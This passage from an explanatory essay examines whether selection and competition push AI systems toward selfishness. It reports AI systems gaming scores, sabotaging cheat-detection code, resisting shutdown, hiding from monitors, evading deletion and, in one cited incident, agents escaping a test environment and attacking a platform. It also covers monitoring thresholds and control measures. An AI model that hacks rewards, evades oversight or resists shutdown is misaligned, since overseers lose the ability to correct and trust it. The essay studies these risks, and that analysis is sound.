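Both cases show a gap between what the researcher wanted and what the score rewarded. The programs and creatures were probably too simple to have goals of their own. Hubinger and colleagues call closing this gap outer alignment. They call closing the gap between the score and the system's own goal inner alignment, which is the subject of the inclusive-fitness argument. Sims's towers did exactly what the score rewarded, whereas a person using contraception does something that selection would penalise.

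In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes how a capable system could go wrong in the same way as the towers. Reinforcement learning can shape a system's motives to match its reward so closely that the system pursues errors in the reward as well. If the reward includes human approval, for example, the system might force people to approve. Someone who relied only on the evolutionary argument would expect systems to care too little about their reward, and might overlook the danger of systems that care about it too much.

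### When models learn to exploit a score

Recent experiments test more directly whether a habit of exploiting scores changes a model's other behaviour. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) collected about a thousand examples of an assistant gaming simple scoring methods on harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a short function. They then fine-tuned several language models to imitate the examples.

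The trained models also exploited scores in new settings, preferring less knowledgeable graders when they could choose who would grade their work. The largest model, GPT-4.1, sometimes wrote about establishing a dictatorship or tried to avoid being shut down, although nothing like this appeared in the training examples. The models were copying exploits that the researchers had supplied, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such exploits.

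In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used reinforcement learning instead. They first gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early so that the test system would record a pass. They then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training process that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to behave badly in other ways. When asked to help write code to detect this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

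This experiment is closer to ordinary training than the first, but the researchers still chose vulnerable tasks and told the model about the exploits. The result shows that a flawed score can have effects far beyond the task it measures, but not how likely this is in a typical model.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the training instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The tasks and scoring were the same, so the difference must have come from how the model interpreted its own behaviour. A model can do this because it has learned from human writing what cheating usually implies about someone. Our ancestors evolved without any explanation of why their traits were selected, so human evolution offers little guidance on how much such explanations can change what a trained system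 wants.

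## Would competition among AI systems select for selfishness?

Competition among AI systems would probably select for selfishness if the systems controlled their own copying. While people decide which systems to copy, competition selects for whatever those people reward, which may be obedience, flattery or skill at warfare. Most of the disagreement is about how much control people have and how well they can tell what they are rewarding. Because competition acts on finished systems, it can spread a trait that no training run rewarded.

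### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known argument that competition will favour selfish systems is from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, starts from Lewontin's three conditions and expects AI systems to meet them all:

1. Systems vary, because companies, armies and private users want different things from them.
2. New systems resemble older ones, because developers modify earlier versions, reuse their data and architectures, or train on their output.
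3. Some systems spread more than others, because customers prefer them and rival companies imitate them.

He then adds the premises that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that competition may weaken safety measures so much that selection shapes AI systems more than their developers' intentions do.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. A gene that made males care for all cubs would soon disappear. Similarly, an AI system with the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught", and may lose business to it.

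Self-preservation can spread even if no system wants to survive. Suppose companies run 100 AI systems. Ninety are easy to switch off, and ten are so entangled in daily work that removing them causes disruption. Each month the companies retire 10 per cent of the easy ones and 2 per cent of the entangled ones, and replace them with copies of the systems still running. The entangled share rises from 10 to about 24 per cent in a year and to 46 per cent in two years.

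Hendrycks thinks competition has already eroded safety. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, while later deep learning systems are more capable but much harder to understand. He expects competition to push companies to drop human checks too, because a company that keeps them will be slower than its rivals. Even selfish people depend on one another, but he expects AI systems eventually to manage without people, which would remove one of the usual reasons to cooperate.

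The argument's force depends partly on how broadly one defines "selfish". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word to any AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless. That definition would also cover a tractor that replaces farm workers. Such a broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, because a catastrophe would require something much more specific, such as systems that resist human control.

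### Selection by breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They point out that the conditions do not specify who does the selecting. For example, people have often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, and this selection has made many breeds docile.

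Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems so far are clearly domesticated. OpenAI decided what to build and release as GPT-5, and GPT-4 did not produce it by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two definitions of selection. He uses the broader one, which includes breeding, to show that selection applies to AI, and then predicts the traits that blind selection usually produces. Hendrycks sets the distinction aside in an appendix on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. That is reasonable when asking whether selection occurs, but the traits that result depend heavily on who selects.

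A breeder can reverse the outcome in the case of the entangled systems. If the companies start looking for entangled systems and retire an extra 8 per cent of those remaining each month, their advantage almost disappears. If they retire 15 per cent, the easy systems spread instead. The companies need a way to recognise entanglement and a reason to act on it. A reason to act may be harder to find when the entangled systems are also the most useful.

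A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue only that such traits would reflect what the breeders wanted.

However, companies under pressure may not act like careful breeders. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made flying safer, because airlines that neglected safety lost customers and money. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich also cite nuclear power, which became one of the safest energy sources despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

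These examples depend on people noticing the danger and punishing the company for it. Passengers care about airline safety because they are on the plane. A company whose AI system deceives someone else's customers may profit from the deception, so the pressure has to come from regulators and courts. Boudry and Friederich list both among the forces that made older technologies safer, but they concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, because it has many more uses and engineers understand much less about how it works.

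### Degrees of Darwinism

Boudry and Friederich borrow their framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued in 2009 that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. He places each evolving population in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. Animals that inherit small random changes and succeed because of their own traits are clear cases of Darwinian evolution. Most computer viruses are marginal cases, because they copy themselves at different rates but do not mutate. Empires are also marginal, because they grow at different rates without clearly reproducing.

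| Dimension | Strongly Darwinian population | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional random errors | Nearly exact; developers make most changes deliberately |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many systems, including rivals' |
| Effect of a small change on fitness | Usually small | Small for most weights, but often fatal for code |
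| Reason for success | The individual's own traits | Partly the developer's money and existing customers |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

AI development is far from the centre on most of these dimensions. In Hendrycks's own example of web browsers, Microsoft helped Internet Explorer survive by preventing users from removing it, which shows why success may have little to do with a system's traits. Boudry and Friederich consider deliberate selection the most important difference.

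They also argue that natural selection has less effect when lineages borrow heavily from one another. This seems too strong. Bacteria pick up genes from distant relatives, yet antibiotics still select strongly for resistance. With borrowing, selection acts on the pieces that pass between lineages instead of on whole lineages. A trick that helps AI systems pass safety tests could spread this way among systems with little else in common.

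Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, gives another reason to treat current AI as a marginal case. A retrained system can keep its improvements, but it persists "without descent" because it doesn't produce offspring that compete with one another. This would change if AI systems replicated. Rainey compares several ways in which something made within a lineage can affect that lineage's evolution, and transmissible cancers are the most worrying. Some tumours in dogs and Tasmanian devils began as ordinary body cells and now spread from animal to animal as separate lineages, which shows that part of a larger system can escape its controls and evolve independently.

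### When AI becomes evolvable

In *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that AI may be approaching such an escape. According to the abstract on The Living Library, AI becomes evolvable when its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. That requires replication, inheritance, variation and selection, but not human-level intelligence, so the danger could arrive well before AI surpasses people.

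Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* bases its account of the "ecosystem" scenario, in which nobody controls selection, partly on evidence from simulations. In one, Tierra, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved among them, followed by parasites of the parasites. The programs were simple and confined to a closed environment, so Tierra is good evidence about what uncontrolled selection produces but not about how likely such selection is to begin.

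Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI to evolve much faster than organisms, because it can inherit acquired traits and design its own improvements. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* adds that a language model could predict which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them. Bacteria also acquire genes from other organisms, but they cannot search for the ones they need.

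These advantages make fast improvement more likely, but they weaken the case that blind selection would make AI systems selfish. Deliberate design and borrowed code are two of the features that Boudry and Friederich use to show that AI development isn't strongly Darwinian. A system that designs improvements for its user could advance very quickly without becoming selfish. One that looks for code to help itself survive already has a selfish aim, and the origin of that aim still has to be explained.

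The April paper also raises several objections to the comparison with domestication, which Boudry quotes and answers. One is that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, which hardly affect whether people can control them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control other animals. Boudry replies that chess computers have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, whereas an agent that can plan and write code could use those abilities against its overseers.

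Another objection is that nobody controls the copying of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Platforms may then select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and adversaries for offensive capability. Boudry answers that thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without central direction, and their different preferences produced many breeds instead of one dominant type. He compares harmful AI products to cigarettes, which companies deliberately designed to be addictive. This shows that having many breeders does not make selection blind. But a product can do great harm even if it has no will to survive, since cigarettes killed a great many people.

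The two sides largely agree about what would happen if AI systems "went feral", escaping human control and reproducing on their own. Attempts to delete them would favour those hardest to delete, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies are running and 100 of them are good at evading detection. Each sweep deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and 10 per cent of the evasive ones, and the survivors then multiply back to a million. Evasive copies make up about 0.9 per cent of the population after one sweep, 45 per cent after two and 99 per cent after three.

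Boudry still thinks a long arms race is more likely than a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either side winning, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He acknowledges that humans drove several large animal species to extinction, but notes that those animals had no intelligent defenders, whereas well-behaved AI systems would defend against feral ones. His argument depends on the defending systems remaining loyal and being about as capable as the feral ones.

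A feral system would also start with the traits its developers had given it. A commenter on Boudry's post observes that feral dogs are much friendlier to people than wolves are, even after generations without selective breeding. AI systems might also stay fairly docile for some time after an escape, although selection could remove that docility much faster than in dogs if the systems reproduced in hours.

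### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his criticisms into a commentary for the same journal. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) begin *Reply to Boudry* with the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious harm. They want governments to plan for the possibility that AI will cause society to collapse, because some experts think it could.

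Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can also do harm. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine because of rare blood clots, although by his account the disease caused far more of them. This is a reasonable objection to a general slowdown of AI, which could delay valuable products. It has little bearing on a narrower ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which both sides support, because few useful products depend on such agents.

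Their sharpest disagreement is about testing. Müller and colleagues argue that breeders of complex AI will be able to judge only its behaviour and will therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system does serious harm once in every 100,000 tasks, a developer who tries it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no serious harm. If customers then give it ten million tasks, it will cause serious harm about a hundred times.

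Boudry accepts that this is a risk but points out that breeders selected traits for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Sometimes this went wrong, as when potato breeders produced poisonous varieties. But a bad potato variety spreads slowly, while a developer can release a flawed AI system to millions of people within days. The history of breeding shows that people can select useful traits without understanding them, but it gives little reason to expect AI failures to stay small.

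Müller and colleagues also worry that deception would give AI systems leverage over people, which they could use to gain further abilities, including replication. Boudry answers that a language model only appears to deceive, because it has learned to continue stories in which people deceive others. A moth whose wing pattern fools birds doesn't understand deception either, but the genes for that pattern become more common when it fools them. He sees no such feedback for a language model, whose future does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

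This overlooks the feedback that developers provide. They decide which models to keep partly by using tests and users' ratings, and they may train new models on the old ones' answers. If an answer that merely looks honest scores as well as an honest one, selection favours neither, and if it scores better, selection favours it. Hendrycks predicts that selection will favour flattery, since people often reward a system for agreeing with them. Boudry himself describes current systems as sycophantic and attributes this to domestication.

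Boudry and Friederich had raised the related objection that a system hiding selfish motives from its breeders must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain how the selfishness evolved. But concealment can evolve in systems that aren't selfish to begin with. The self-copying programs in Ofria's experiment, described in the previous section, had no motives to hide, yet his test selected the ones that behaved differently while he was measuring them.

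Ofria eventually noticed and changed the test, which supports Boudry's further point that deception can build up over many generations only if developers repeatedly fail to respond. When they find deception and retrain the model, its successors inherit less of the trait. This makes the inheritance term in the Price equation negative, which can cancel the increase from selection, but only for deception that developers detect.

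Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or authorisation. They say this copying isn't yet a result of evolution but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. In their April paper, they had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry replied that the COVID virus's lineage had undergone hundreds of millions of years of selection in wild animals, while AI systems have always been domesticated.

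Müller and colleagues say that Boudry misread their comparison. They meant that scientists knew before the pandemic how new diseases reach people, so stricter regulation could have reduced the danger. Boudry doubts that anyone could have listed every route in advance. His point about the virus's long history is a good reason not to expect a finely adapted AI parasite soon. But a virus has to evolve every ability it uses, while an escaped AI system would start with whatever it learned in training, including how to write code.

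### Evolution as a physical process

Some people deny that human or artificial designers could take over from evolution. They argue that although a programmer can replace a genetic algorithm with gradient descent, nobody can replace evolution in the physical world. Anything whose effects help to preserve or copy it will tend to become more common, whether it is a gene, a program or a machine.

On this view, even a single AI that controlled the world would be a population of parts. Its chips, programs and factories would vary and need replacing, and the parts that did most to get copies of themselves made would become more common. Over time the system would come to serve the needs of machines, which differ greatly from those of living things. A sophisticated learning algorithm would not prevent this, because it would only supply more variants for selection to act on.

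The premise is correct but, like the Price equation, it covers every case, including a breeder's choices, so it cannot predict which traits will spread or how quickly. The human body is also a population of cells, and those that divide too freely have an advantage over their neighbours. Yet most bodies suppress them for decades by repairing DNA and killing damaged cells. This control sometimes fails and cancer results, but cancer is rare in young people.

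Computers can suppress accidental variation even better, because they can compare a copy with the original and discard it if a single bit differs. Deliberate changes are a harder problem, because checking for copying errors doesn't reveal their long-term effects. Boudry and Friederich think a superintelligent system would direct its own evolution instead of leaving it to a blind process. The physical argument is a reason to doubt that its control would be perfect, but not to expect that control to fail soon.

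### Detecting uncontrolled selection

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* proposes a strict test for whether computers could evolve to succeed humans. They would have to replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. By the time AI systems passed that test, it might be too late to stop them.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want developers to look for the ingredients earlier. They suggest assessing five properties of an AI agent and the software around it:

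- whether it can create new copies or instances by itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools, code or weights persist in later versions
- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting itself or merging with other models
- whether rewards, benchmarks, users or the need to survive favour some variants over others
- whether it has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computing

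Developers of powerful agents would keep records of each system's ancestry, including changes to its prompts and memory. They would not release an agent that could obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. They would also need a way to revoke any variant and would have to show in advance that it could be shut down. Rana and Singh give no numerical limits, so regulators would still have to decide how much of each property is too much.

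The five properties show whether evolution is possible, but not who controls it. The Darwin Gödel Machine has at least four of them, since its agents write modified versions of themselves and benchmarks determine which become parents. It is still a breeding programme, because researchers chose the benchmarks and can stop the search. Detecting a change from breeding to uncontrolled selection requires observing how the systems spread.

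| What to observe | Breeding | Uncontrolled selection |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts new copies | People who can refuse | The systems, with computing power they obtained themselves |
| What happens to rejected variants | They stop running | They continue to run and reproduce elsewhere |
| Which traits become common | Those that developers or users reward | Those that help copies to survive, even when people try to remove them |
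| What happens when people change their criteria | Later versions change too | The lineage hardly responds |

Ancestry records would let investigators measure the evidence in the third row. Suppose they find 1,000 unauthorised copies of an agent, 100 of which hide from monitoring software. If the copies that hide leave three descendants each and the others leave two, the share that hides rises from 10 to about 14 per cent in one generation. That rise could be due to chance, but a similar rise over several generations, in a trait that nobody had chosen, would be strong evidence of uncontrolled selection.

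Humans could also gradually lose control of AI systems that never escape. If AI systems propose their own successors and human reviewers approve 999 out of every 1,000, the reviewers exert almost no selection, even though a human approved every copy made. Regulators would need to know how often reviewers reject a proposal and whether unsafe traits make rejection more likely.

A commenter on Boudry's July post thinks the boundary has already collapsed, citing the incident that month in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The commenter describes the agents' behaviour as a form of self-preservation and replication. The incident shows that agents can act far outside the limits their developers set, but METR, which investigated it, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. For uncontrolled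 selection to begin, escaped agents would also have to keep running, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of copies.
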